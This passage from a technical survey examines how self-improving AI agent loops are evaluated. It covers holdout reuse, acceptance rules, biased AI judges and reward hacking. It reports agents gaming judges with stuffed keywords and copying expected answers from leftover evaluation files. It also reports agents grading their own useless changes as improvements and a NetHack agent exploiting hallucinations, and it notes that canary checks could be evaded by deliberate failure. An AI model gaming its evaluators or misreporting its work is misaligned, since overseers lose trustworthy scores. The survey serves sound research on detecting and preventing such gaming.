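3. If the score beats R by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, release it, and make it the new R.
4. Otherwise, release R again.

A participant whose candidate falls short learns only that it was not a clear improvement. Since each release raises R by about η, there can be only about 1/η releases. A short message could then describe the whole history of answers, which limits how many candidates the answers can lead to, and few of those will fit the hidden set by luck. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the error after k candidates is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). No method can reduce the error below the order of √(log k/n).

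The proof assumes that the hidden tasks are independent random draws from the kind of task people care about, and that participants learn about them only through the released scores. Its formula is also too conservative for choosing the size of a test set. It would require more than 30,000 tasks to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 10 points for 80 candidates.

A second, more practical version of the Ladder replaces the fixed margin with one standard error of the difference between the new candidate and the best one, measured on the same examples. Under Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack, with 4,000 hidden labels, this version's bias stayed small while the bias of Kaggle's usual leaderboard grew rapidly.

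Running several searches at once weakens the Ladder's protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A loop that develops several lines of descent in parallel, each with its own best score, resembles a participant with several accounts. The Darwin Gödel Machine reveals even more information about the hidden examples, because every child's score affects its chance of becoming a parent.

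The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues relies on comparing hidden scores with visible ones. They call the algorithm Thresholdout:

1. Score the candidate on the visible tasks and on the hidden ones.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, return the visible score.
3. If they differ by more, return the hidden score with a small random amount added, and take one from a fixed budget.
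4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The algorithm also varies the threshold slightly at random. The random amounts come from differential privacy, a technique that keeps any single data point from noticeably affecting the answers. For m candidates and a budget of B, every answer is within τ of the truth with probability 1 − β, as long as the budget lasts, if the number of hidden tasks is of the order of

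ln(m/β)/τ² × min(B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ)))

The first factor is roughly the number of hidden tasks needed for m candidates fixed in advance, and the second is the increase needed when candidates can depend on earlier answers. A loop can test a huge number of candidates as long as few of them overfit the visible tasks. On the random data above, with a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. Its guarantee also assumes independent random draws and is even looser than the Ladder's. With the constants in the proof, 80 candidates, an error of 10 points and a budget of one would require over a million hidden tasks. Dwork and colleagues used much weaker settings in their experiment and did not intend the proven ones for direct use.

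A gate that returns only "accept" or "reject" needs far less data. Dwork and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that answers only yes or no, and their counting argument applies to a loop that learns only the gate's verdicts. If the gate accepts at most 4 of 80 candidates, its answers can lead the loop to no more than about 26 million different candidates. About 1,000 hidden tasks are then enough for every score to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. For most loops, returning only the verdict looks like the most useful part of this theory.

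*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that comes close to this. The agents that write its edits never see the hidden cases or details of failures on them, and the controlling program extracts only the overall pass rate. In the largest test, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 hidden ones. The paper treats this as good evidence of generalisation, but more than a tenth of tasks in *WatchPoint* changed result between identical runs, so a gain of two cases could easily be noise.

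### Acceptance rules in current loops

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), which sets out a general framework for these loops, includes a gate that requires no decline on a held-out set of tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, apply such a rule to two sets at once. Their loop runs an agent on "held-in" tasks, groups its failures by cause, and has the same model propose several small edits to its own harness. It then tests each edit on those tasks and on "held-out" tasks that the model never sees, with two attempts per task. If Δ_in and Δ_ho are the changes in the number of passes on the two sets, the loop accepts an edit when

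Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

The rule makes no allowance for noise in the scores. A useless edit is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so without ties it would pass half the time on each set and a quarter of the time on both. Ties raise this chance a little. The table gives the chance of acceptance if every attempt is independent and the current harness passes half of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Self-Harness made 86 held-in and 42 held-out attempts per candidate. On AppWorld, where agents operate several applications, it made 180 of each.

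| True effect of the edit | Accepted, 86 and 42 attempts | Accepted, 180 and 180 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 10% | 3% |
| No effect | 28% | 27% |
| 5 points better | 55% | 71% |
| 10 points better | 78% | 95% |

On the smaller benchmark, the rule rejects 45% of edits that would raise the score by 5 points and accepts 28% of those that have no effect. More attempts make it better at accepting helpful edits but hardly change how often it accepts useless ones. Even with ten times as many attempts on Terminal-Bench, it would accept a useless edit 26% of the time, because the threshold is still zero. If a round contains four useless edits, the rule accepts about one on average.

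Accepting any edit that raises the total score would let through more useless edits, almost half of them. It would also accept more of the good ones, 77% of those that help by 5 points on the smaller benchmark. Using the second set therefore filters out more useless edits but also more improvements. Useless edits make a harness longer and harder to understand. Self-Harness also merges all the edits accepted in a round, and its published algorithm doesn't test the combination before adopting it.

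Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report higher final scores on both sets for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. This consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule discards any edit that lowers the score on either set. Since the held-out tasks helped to select the edits, the scores on them are subject to the winner's curse. Some gains are far too large for that to matter, such as the model GLM-5's rise from 41.1% to 77.8% on AppWorld's held-out tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, however, its held-out score rose from 48.5% to 50.0%, or one more success in 66 attempts. A third set of tasks, used only once at the end, would have shown how much of each gain was real.

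*AgentAssemble* (2026), a loop for agents that assemble 3D objects with moving parts, requires a candidate to beat the current champion by a margin. It runs each candidate three times on each of 40 objects, and the candidate must lead by 1.5 standard errors of the 40 differences. An edit with no real effect would pass about 7% of the time. The loop also runs the champion again in every round and pools the results, so a lucky early score counts for less over time. If a rejected candidate was ahead by at least half a standard error, the loop runs it three more times per object and decides again. This happened once, and the candidate was rejected again.

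Testing both versions on the same tasks removes the noise caused by differences in difficulty between tasks. *SAGE* (2026) compares the old and new versions task by task and keeps an edit only if chance is unlikely to explain the pattern of fixes and breakages. *PACE* (2026) uses the tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. Its test remains valid however often the loop checks the results, so the loop can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In its experiments, 30% to 100% of the changes accepted by a rule that took any higher score were false improvements, and the test eliminated them. The stricter loop also missed some progress, keeping 78% of an improvement of 0.18 in one setting. The test also can't detect edits that help only on the tasks it uses.

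None of this stops an edit from fixing some tasks while breaking others that used to work. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine scores each change but doesn't protect the cases that passed before. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule with two conditions. An edit must improve the score enough on the tasks the agent fails, and its average change on the tasks the agent passes, up or down, must stay below a limit. If an agent passes 60% of tasks and the limit is 5 points, changes on those tasks can lower the overall score by at most 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The gain from failed tasks must exceed that loss plus an allowance for measurement error. The guarantee requires fresh reference data after each adopted edit, which brings back the problem of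 finding new tasks.

### What repeated runs cost

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of runs. On 500 tasks with median noise, detecting a gain of 5 points takes two runs of each agent, 2 points takes nine, and 1 point takes 36.

Smaller sets of tasks make each run cheaper but noisier. On 60 tasks, detecting a 5-point gain takes about 12 runs. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 per 60-task run, that would be $4,200 per candidate and $336,000 for 80 candidates, while the whole search cost $22,000. Few teams would pay this to avoid an occasional bad choice, particularly in a loop that keeps weaker agents and can return to them. A bad choice does more harm in a loop that replaces its only agent after each decision.

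Evaluation takes fewer attempts if every candidate is screened roughly and only the finalists are tested thoroughly. Running 100 equally good candidates on 1,000 tasks each takes 100,000 attempts, and the winner's score is 4 points too high. Running them on 100 tasks each and then testing the top five on 1,000 fresh tasks each takes 15,000 attempts, and the winner's second score is only about 1.8 points too high. However, the first stage may eliminate a good candidate by chance.

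When fresh tasks are scarce, people can split the tasks they have, choose a candidate on one part and score it on the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats this over many splits to estimate how good the selected prompts are. In one set of comparisons, its error stayed between −0.09 and −0.03 percentage points, far smaller than the error of a method designed to score prompts with little computation.

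Benchmarks have begun to require repeated attempts at each task. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which develops cheaper ways to compare coding agents, reports that Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five attempts per task for its leaderboard. Repeats are unnecessary when a program can calculate a score exactly, as when AlphaEvolve searches for a mathematical construction. Agents tend to need more testing as they improve. Cai and colleagues show that gains near the maximum score are smaller and can take more testing to confirm. If a loop has already used the same tasks for many rounds, adding new tasks is more useful than repeating old ones, because new tasks reduce both the error from noise and the error from reusing tasks.

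## AI models as judges

Repeated runs and fresh tasks make a score more reliable only if something can check each result. No test suite can check whether a contract review found the important risks or whether a research paper deserves publication, so improvement loops often use an AI judge for such tasks. The judge also makes errors, and because the loop keeps the highest-scoring outputs, it tends to keep those the judge overrates.

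### What a judge receives and returns

An AI judge receives a prompt containing the task, the output to grade and grading instructions. The prompt may also include a rubric, a reference answer or a log of what the agent did. The judge returns a verdict, such as "pass" or a score from 1 to 5, usually with an explanation. Some judges are agents themselves and can open files or run code before giving a verdict. Ordinary code then extracts the verdict and passes it to the self-improvement loop.

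*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes loops that improved prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review in production over several months. In one set of tasks, an agent reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks the rules, quotes the offending words and explains the problem. Code can compare the decision and the quotation with a human reviewer's, but an AI judge is needed to check whether two differently worded explanations describe the same problem. According to the paper, AI judges are the only scalable way to compare meanings, but they should advise the loop and leave the final decision to fixed checks.

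### Systematic errors

Judges are often too lenient, especially with work that looks tidy. In one of the paper's examples, a service kept allocating memory without releasing it and would eventually have crashed. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained login credentials for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive. The judge had examined the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully would probably not have helped.

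Judges can also be too strict. One contract clause set an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal and contained a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the judge failed it for not flagging the semicolon. In another case, a judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase. *Veritas* finds that on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, AI-written verifiers err mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official verifiers more often accept wrong ones. Raising or lowering every score can't correct these errors, because some judgments are too strict and others too lenient.

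Some judges also favour text like their own. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) cites research in which language models that were better at recognising their own outputs also preferred them more strongly. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers decided whether to accept machine-learning papers. One reviewer accepted 45% of the papers by people and between 64% and 86% of those by three AI writers. No human experts graded the AI papers, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A reviewer with an older prompt accepted 13% of the human papers but at most 5% of the AI ones. People therefore need to measure this preference separately for each judge.

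The format of the reply also matters because a language model writes from left to right. A judge that gives its score first can only justify that score afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of work on a judge that scored the code quality of 54 repositories. The table shows how often the judge's score exactly matched a reference score.

| Version of the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error (points) |
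|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| Score limits for memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 23 | 0.72 |
| Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Moving the score to the end of the reply brought the largest gain, and the paper calls it the only reliable improvement. Four rounds of changes to the instructions barely helped. However, the final version produced only three more exact matches than the original rubric, and each figure comes from a single run with one family of models.

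### Why averaging does not remove these errors

A judge's score can be written as

score = quality + bias + noise

Asking the judge the same question m times and averaging the answers divides the typical size of the noise by √m but does not reduce the bias. The biases above depend on what an output looks like, so they favour some candidates over others. A bias that added the same amount to every score would do little harm, because it would not change the order of the candidates.

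Averaging a biased judge's verdicts can make a self-improvement loop more likely to keep the worse candidate. Suppose candidate A deserves 3.5 points and candidate B deserves 3.2, but the judge adds half a point for B's style, so B's scores average 3.7. If the noise in one verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, B beats A 61% of the time when the judge grades each candidate once, and 92% of the time when the loop averages 25 verdicts on each. Using several different judges helps only as far as their biases differ.

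Selection can also exploit a judge's biases that nobody knew about. In one of the production loops, the judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers and gave too much weight to certain keywords. The model that proposed edits added an instruction for the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems.

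### Failures in production loops

The same thing can happen when people use a loop to improve the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that a code-quality judge, tuned on 15 directories that senior engineers had scored, exactly matched 80% of their scores (12 of 15). With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the reference scores on all 54 repositories (28 of 54). If the 54 include the original 15 and the judge's verdicts on those did not change, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

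Overfitting to the 15 directories probably explains much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. A result of 12 out of 15 has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Also, the reference scores for the other 39 directories came from another language model. That model had been tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Most of the 51.9% therefore measures agreement with a model, and some of the mismatches may be that model's mistakes.

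Several other failures came from the code and data around the judge. In an early prototype, the model that proposed edits replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then replied in prose without any scores, and the program that read its replies entered a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. Since the human scores averaged close to 3, the judge's average error against them fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The loop therefore adopted the placeholder, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

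In another case, a program that imported human reviews marked some faulty clauses as acceptable. One of them belonged to an agreement that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge applied the label it had received and deducted points. The loop then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, so one wrong label made the agent worse at a whole class of problems.

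In early runs, agents could also browse a workspace that held the results of previous evaluations. Some agents found the expected answers there and copied them word for word. On 47 contract cases, this produced a score of 100%, compared with 68.1% after the old results were deleted and file access was removed. Across six sets of tasks, the runs that copied answers all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. A faulty test case revealed the copying because it required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which no honest review would do.

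The developers now plant impossible cases, which they call canaries. A perfect score triggers an audit before the loop accepts any change. Canaries can reveal cheating by methods nobody anticipated, though an agent could avoid detection by deliberately failing them.

The current system, PROCTOR, also divides the work among several models. One diagnoses failures, another writes edits, and a third, the Teacher, grades the edits. Only a central coordinating agent can run tests or apply edits. Before the Teacher sees an edit, simple code checks its size, searches it for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirms that the edited prompt still works. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection by these checks. After applying an edit, the coordinator runs the tests again and undoes the edit if the pass rate has fallen.

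Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. In six cases, the Teacher had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Retesting was therefore essential, but it doesn't help when the judge scoring the retest is wrong. The paper has no fixed check that would stop a judge from ranking a semicolon above a three-year commitment or rejecting a correct explanation because it uses unfamiliar words. The model that writes edits also gets up to three attempts and retains the Teacher's objections between them, so the final attempt may be more likely to get the Teacher's approval without being a better edit.

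### When the agent grades itself

Park and Choi compared an AI judge with an agent that grades itself. Their agent made six changes per run to a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A formula that the agent couldn't see determined how many simulated users signed up, based on whether the page had a clear sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text.

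One version of the loop accepted a change if the agent said it was an improvement. Another used a stronger model as a judge, which read the complete files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The last accepted a change only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each version ran three times, starting from about 33 sign-ups. In each, 10 of the 18 proposed changes brought no gain.

| Who decides | Changes without gain accepted | Real improvements rejected | Final sign-ups (average) |
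|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| A stronger AI judge | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| The simulated result | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

The agent called all 54 changes improvements, so its judgments did not distinguish good changes from bad ones. In the self-grading runs, sign-ups peaked at an average of 95.0, then fell 19% as the loop accepted more changes. In one run, the agent removed obstacles and rewrote the page, raising sign-ups from 33 to 104. It then added customer praise and other standard marketing elements, which reduced sign-ups to 91.

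The judge did better than the agent, but it had to guess how the simulated users would respond. The zeros in the bottom row are true by definition, because that loop used the same number that defined success. The size of the gap also depends on the formula. Removing an email verification step raised the count by 7, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified sign-ups, and a real company might well agree.

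Park and Choi also ran a control in which success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge made no errors, but half of the changes the self-grading loop accepted were useless. This supports the narrower conclusion that a capable judge can work well when the text contains the evidence it needs, but can't replace measurement when success depends on something outside the text.

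In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven models each write programs to play five Atari games, along with their own tests for those programs. The agents revised both the programs and the tests over ten rounds. Guo and colleagues call the difference between an agent's score on its own tests and its performance in a hidden evaluation the "verifier-deployment gap".

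All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their agents' own tests, but 15 of them did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's program for the game Seaquest passed all its own tests but scored 0 in the hidden evaluation, where random play scored 68.4. Part of the gap may be unfair to the agents, because the hidden evaluation changed how the games responded, for instance by sometimes repeating an action. But this seems unlikely to explain why so many programs did worse than random play.

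Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any rule for accepting changes can do with the evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance of rejecting a change that does no harm, and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Let P₊ be the distribution of the visible evidence for harmless changes and P₋ its distribution for harmful ones. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. One such event is that the rule accepts the change, which has probability 1 − α for harmless changes and β for harmful ones. So (1 − α) − β can't exceed TV, which means α + β is at least 1 − TV. If TV is 0.2, at least one of the two error rates must be 40% or more, however carefully the agent examines the evidence. Park and Choi's judge rejected 3 of 8 improvements and accepted 4 of 10 changes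 without gain, so its error rates added up to about 0.78, compared with 1 for a coin flip.

Guo and colleagues add a hidden audit called SEAL to provide better evidence. Code outside the agent's control runs the old and new programs on fixed game situations and accepts the new one unless it does clearly worse. After a rejection, the loop restores the old program and its tests. On Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle, the average final score rose for all six models in the main comparison, including from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash.

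However, most of SEAL's gain seems to have come from not overwriting a good program, with the hidden audit adding fairly little. In a comparison that gave each version the same number of proposals, the final score averaged over four models was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A loop that used only the agent's own tests, but restored the old program after a rejection, reached 13.9. The comparison covers one game, so the audit may matter more elsewhere.

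Both studies support telling the agent only whether a change passed. Showing agents SEAL's scores lowered the average result for five of the six models and didn't change it for the sixth. When Park and Choi withheld the sign-up figures and returned only the verdict, the final count was 110.0 instead of 113.0, a small difference given that each condition had three runs.

### When agreement becomes the reward

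When a model's own judgments are used to train its weights, they can stop being a useful signal. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a small mathematical model answer each problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and trained the model with a reward of 1 for every attempt that matched it and 0 for the rest. If 14 attempts share a wrong answer and 12 give the right one, training reinforces the wrong answer.

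Rewarding a model for giving the same answer across repeated attempts worked surprisingly well at first, because the answers it repeated were more likely to be correct. On two sets of problems, this training raised accuracy on separate tests about as much as training on the true answers did. On a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to end its replies with nearly the same answer whatever the question. That answer was almost always wrong, but it earned the full reward because the model gave it consistently.

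Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse. Using fixed majority answers from the original model also made training more stable, with comparable accuracy. These answers may be wrong, but the model can't change them by becoming more consistent.

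### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

A judge that never changes can also stop being useful as agents improve. In one of Iacob and colleagues' tests, an AI writer improved until a fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of its papers, so the reviews could no longer show which versions of the writer were better. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, improves judges alongside the agents they grade. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and a successor that chooses parent agents by how well their descendants perform.

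Each candidate contains the code for both an agent and a judge. The search runs in periods called epochs, as follows:

1. Freeze one judge for the whole epoch and use it to grade every agent.
2. Let the search produce other judges, and score them on fixed reference data, such as mathematical proofs with human grades or patches with known test results.
3. At the end of the epoch, compare the judges on that data. Replace the current judge only if a challenger scores higher.
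4. After a replacement, erase every score that depended on the old judge. Grade an old agent again only when the search returns to it.

Freezing the judge makes scores within an epoch comparable, and erasing old scores prevents the search from mixing scores from different judges. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, the ranking of candidates hardly changed after the judge was replaced. Epochs end at doubling intervals, so the loop has to redo at most 2B scores over a search with B evaluations.

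The search compares judges by a cautious estimate of their accuracy. If a judge is right on S reference items and wrong on F, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes how accurate the judge could plausibly be. A judge that is right on 9 of 10 items gets about 0.64, while one that is right on 45 of 50 gets about 0.80. Both were right on 90% of items, but the second estimate is higher because it is based on more items.

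Iacob and colleagues prove that a replacement can't make the judge much worse on the reference data. Let Q(e) be the score that judge e would get on all of that data, and suppose every estimate is within η of Q(e). The new judge has the highest estimate. Its own score may be η lower than its estimate, and the best judge's score may be η higher than that judge's estimate. Therefore

Q(new) ≥ max Q(e) − 2η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

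where the maximum covers all the judges in the comparison, including the old one. If estimates are accurate to within 3 points, the new judge can be at most 6 points worse than the old one. If the loop tests every judge on all the reference data and compares the exact scores, η is zero and every replacement is an improvement on that data.

### What the co-evolved judges achieved

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the evolved agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), while the agent from the same kind of search with fixed evaluation solved 21 (75.0%). Both used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. With so few tasks, the standard error of each percentage is over 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. On the larger Polyglot test, the evolved agent solved 71.7% of 166 tasks against 69.9%, a difference of three tasks, at a lower search cost.

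It is also doubtful that the judge's verdicts led to the better DeepSWE agent. The system replaced its judge 11 times during the search, but only three times before it created the winning agent. Every judge before the final one accepted nearly all patches, including 82% to 100% of those that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such verdicts give the search almost no guidance.

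The system may also have helped because 83% of its accepted code changes affected parts that the agent and judge shared, so an edit intended to improve reviewing could also improve programming. The final judge was better than earlier ones but still weak. On 337 patches that both it and an earlier judge had graded, it accepted 19% of the failing patches, compared with 85% for the earlier judges, but it also rejected more than half of the correct ones.

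The evidence is stronger for writing papers, where no objective test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best writer from the Red Queen search and 21.8% of those by the writer from the search with a fixed reviewer. One of the four reviewers had evolved in the Red Queen search, but the advantage doesn't depend on it. Without that reviewer, the average acceptance rates are 43.7% and 25.7%. However, a writer could also score well with this panel by exploiting a weakness common to AI reviewers.

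For mathematical proofs, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 points, against 4.07 for a human-designed prover. Without the grader that evolved with it, the evolved prover averaged 4.03, against 4.08 for the human-designed prover, which also earned full marks more often. The evolved prover still beat the prover from the fixed-grader search, which averaged 3.60. All of these differences are imprecise because there were only 20 problems.

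### What fixed reference data can guarantee

The reference data prevent the kind of drift that ruined self-rewarded training. Judges and agents can't raise each other's scores just by agreeing, because a new judge also has to do well on labels that neither can change. The 2η bound describes this protection, but it applies only to the reference items and doesn't cover errors in the labels or kinds of output missing from the data.

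Gaps in a judge's reference examples matter because agents keep changing. The reference papers were all written by people, but the judge had to grade papers by AI writers. Iacob and colleagues address this by collecting AI papers that the old reviewer accepted. Rejecting these papers counts for a quarter of a new reviewer's score. Accuracy on human papers that deserved acceptance counts for half, and accuracy on human papers that did not counts for the remaining quarter.

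The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of papers by the search's own AI writers. It was 80% accurate on human papers, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search. Iacob and colleagues say this corrects the preference for AI text. But the rule rewards rejecting any AI paper, good or bad, so similar acceptance rates show that the reviewer is about equally strict with both groups, not that it judges them equally accurately.

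Reusing the reference data also makes them a less reliable test of the judge, as with any hidden test set. The DeepSWE judges, for example, competed repeatedly on the same 114 labelled patches. A separate test set can detect overfitting to those patches, but only fresh labels for a sample of the agents' latest outputs can show whether the judge still works on them. For code, running the tests provides such labels easily, as in the check on the DeepSWE judges. For research papers, experts would have to read the new papers, which is the work the AI judge was meant to spare them.

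## Reward hacking and the forms it takes

Reward hacking means raising the score without serving the intended goal. In one case, an agent filled its explanations with keywords that the AI judge favoured. An improvement loop measures progress only by the score, so it counts reward hacking as progress.

### Hacks, luck and overfitting

A candidate can get an undeserved high score by luck, by overfitting to particular tasks, or by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator. Repeated runs expose luck and fresh tasks expose overfitting, but a candidate that exploits the evaluator often keeps its high score in both checks because the same evaluator scores them.

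| Source of the high score | Same tasks again | Fresh tasks, same evaluator | Independent check of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Falls | Falls | No gain |
| Fit to particular tasks | Stays high | Falls | Gain on the old tasks at most |
| Weakness in the evaluator | Stays high | Usually stays high | No gain |
| Real improvement | Stays high | Stays high | Gain |

A candidate that fails does less harm than one with an undeserved high score, because the loop does not favour candidates that score badly.

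Overfitting and reward hacking overlap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An edit that helps an agent find a configuration file that only three tasks use is overfitting, but the agent still does the work. If the edit contained the answers to those tasks, it would be a hack as well, because the agent would no longer need the skill that the tasks measure.

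Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, look for hacks in the records of individual runs. They require evidence that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the resulting score overstated the agent's ability. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it fails the second condition. They measure the overstatement by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. If an agent scores 1.0 with the answer file and 0.3 without it, the overstatement is 0.7.

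An audit of 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks found differences of 0.45 to 1.00 between the two scores in the cases where they could be compared. These cases show how much a shortcut can distort a score, but they aren't a random sample of benchmark results. An AI judge made the attributions, although the system checked the evidence it cited against the original records.

### When a score can't be hacked

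Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which represents what people want, with a proxy reward that a system optimises instead. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in an improvement loop each candidate agent follows one. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward of policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ for which

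J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward, and the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much. A proxy that also rewards the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen.

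Such harmless omissions become impossible once the set includes every policy, even those that act partly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it is useless because it gives every policy the same value.

A simple version of the argument uses mixtures of policies. If the proxy is unhackable and not useless, some policy is best by both measures and another is worst by both. Both measures can be rescaled so that the best policy scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Suppose another policy then has a true value of 0.5 and a proxy value of 0.7. A mixture that follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst 40% scores 0.6 on both measures, so the other policy beats it on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward. Such a mixture exists whenever a policy's two rescaled values differ, so for an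 unhackable proxy they must match for every policy.

For any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. This theorem applies to improvement loops, which score a finite number of candidates, but it doesn't guarantee that a given benchmark is such a proxy. In a summary of *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse explains that the proof makes a tiny change to the true reward, so the result is unlikely to help in practice. Building a proxy that way requires already knowing the true reward.

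The definition is also very strict because it counts any wrongly ordered pair, even one that no search would ever reach. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy.

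In an improvement loop, the starting agent is a natural base. Suppose it solves 20% of tasks, and a candidate solves 30% but scores 50% by exploiting a weakness in the evaluation. The candidate is better than the starting agent, so this does not count as hacking in the narrower sense. The 20 points gained from the exploit still matter, because they would let it beat a candidate that really solves 40%.

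### Why search finds hacks

A hack doesn't have to be common for a loop to find it. If each proposal independently has a chance p of containing an exploit that wins selection, the chance of meeting at least one in n proposals is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 proposals and 95% after 300. It would be 55% over the 80 turns of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Even if only one proposal in a thousand contained such an exploit, the chance would be 26% after 300. Real proposals aren't independent, since they build on earlier candidates and often repeat ideas, but the calculation shows why a few clean rounds are weak evidence that an evaluator is sound.

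Hacks can also become a larger share of the accepted changes as a run goes on. Suppose that early on, 10% of proposals are real improvements and 1% are hacks that succeed in raising the score. A loop that accepts every change that raises the score would accept one hack for every ten real improvements. If real improvements later also fall to 1% of proposals, half of the accepted changes will be hacks, even though the agent proposes hacks no more often than before.

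Better search can uncover hacks that weaker search missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, researchers trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon of the computer game NetHack. Part of its reward came from a language model's judgements about what counts as progress in the game. The agent achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change appearance at random. When one looked like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success.

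Earlier methods had not found this loophole. The researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more deeply. This is only one case, but it suggests that teams should recheck an evaluator that worked with a weak agent when they switch to a stronger one.

### How the true score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as optimisation against an imperfect score continues. A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. Because asking people for enough judgments would have been expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true score. They then trained smaller reward models on its judgments of pairs of answers, and used these smaller models to produce the proxy score.

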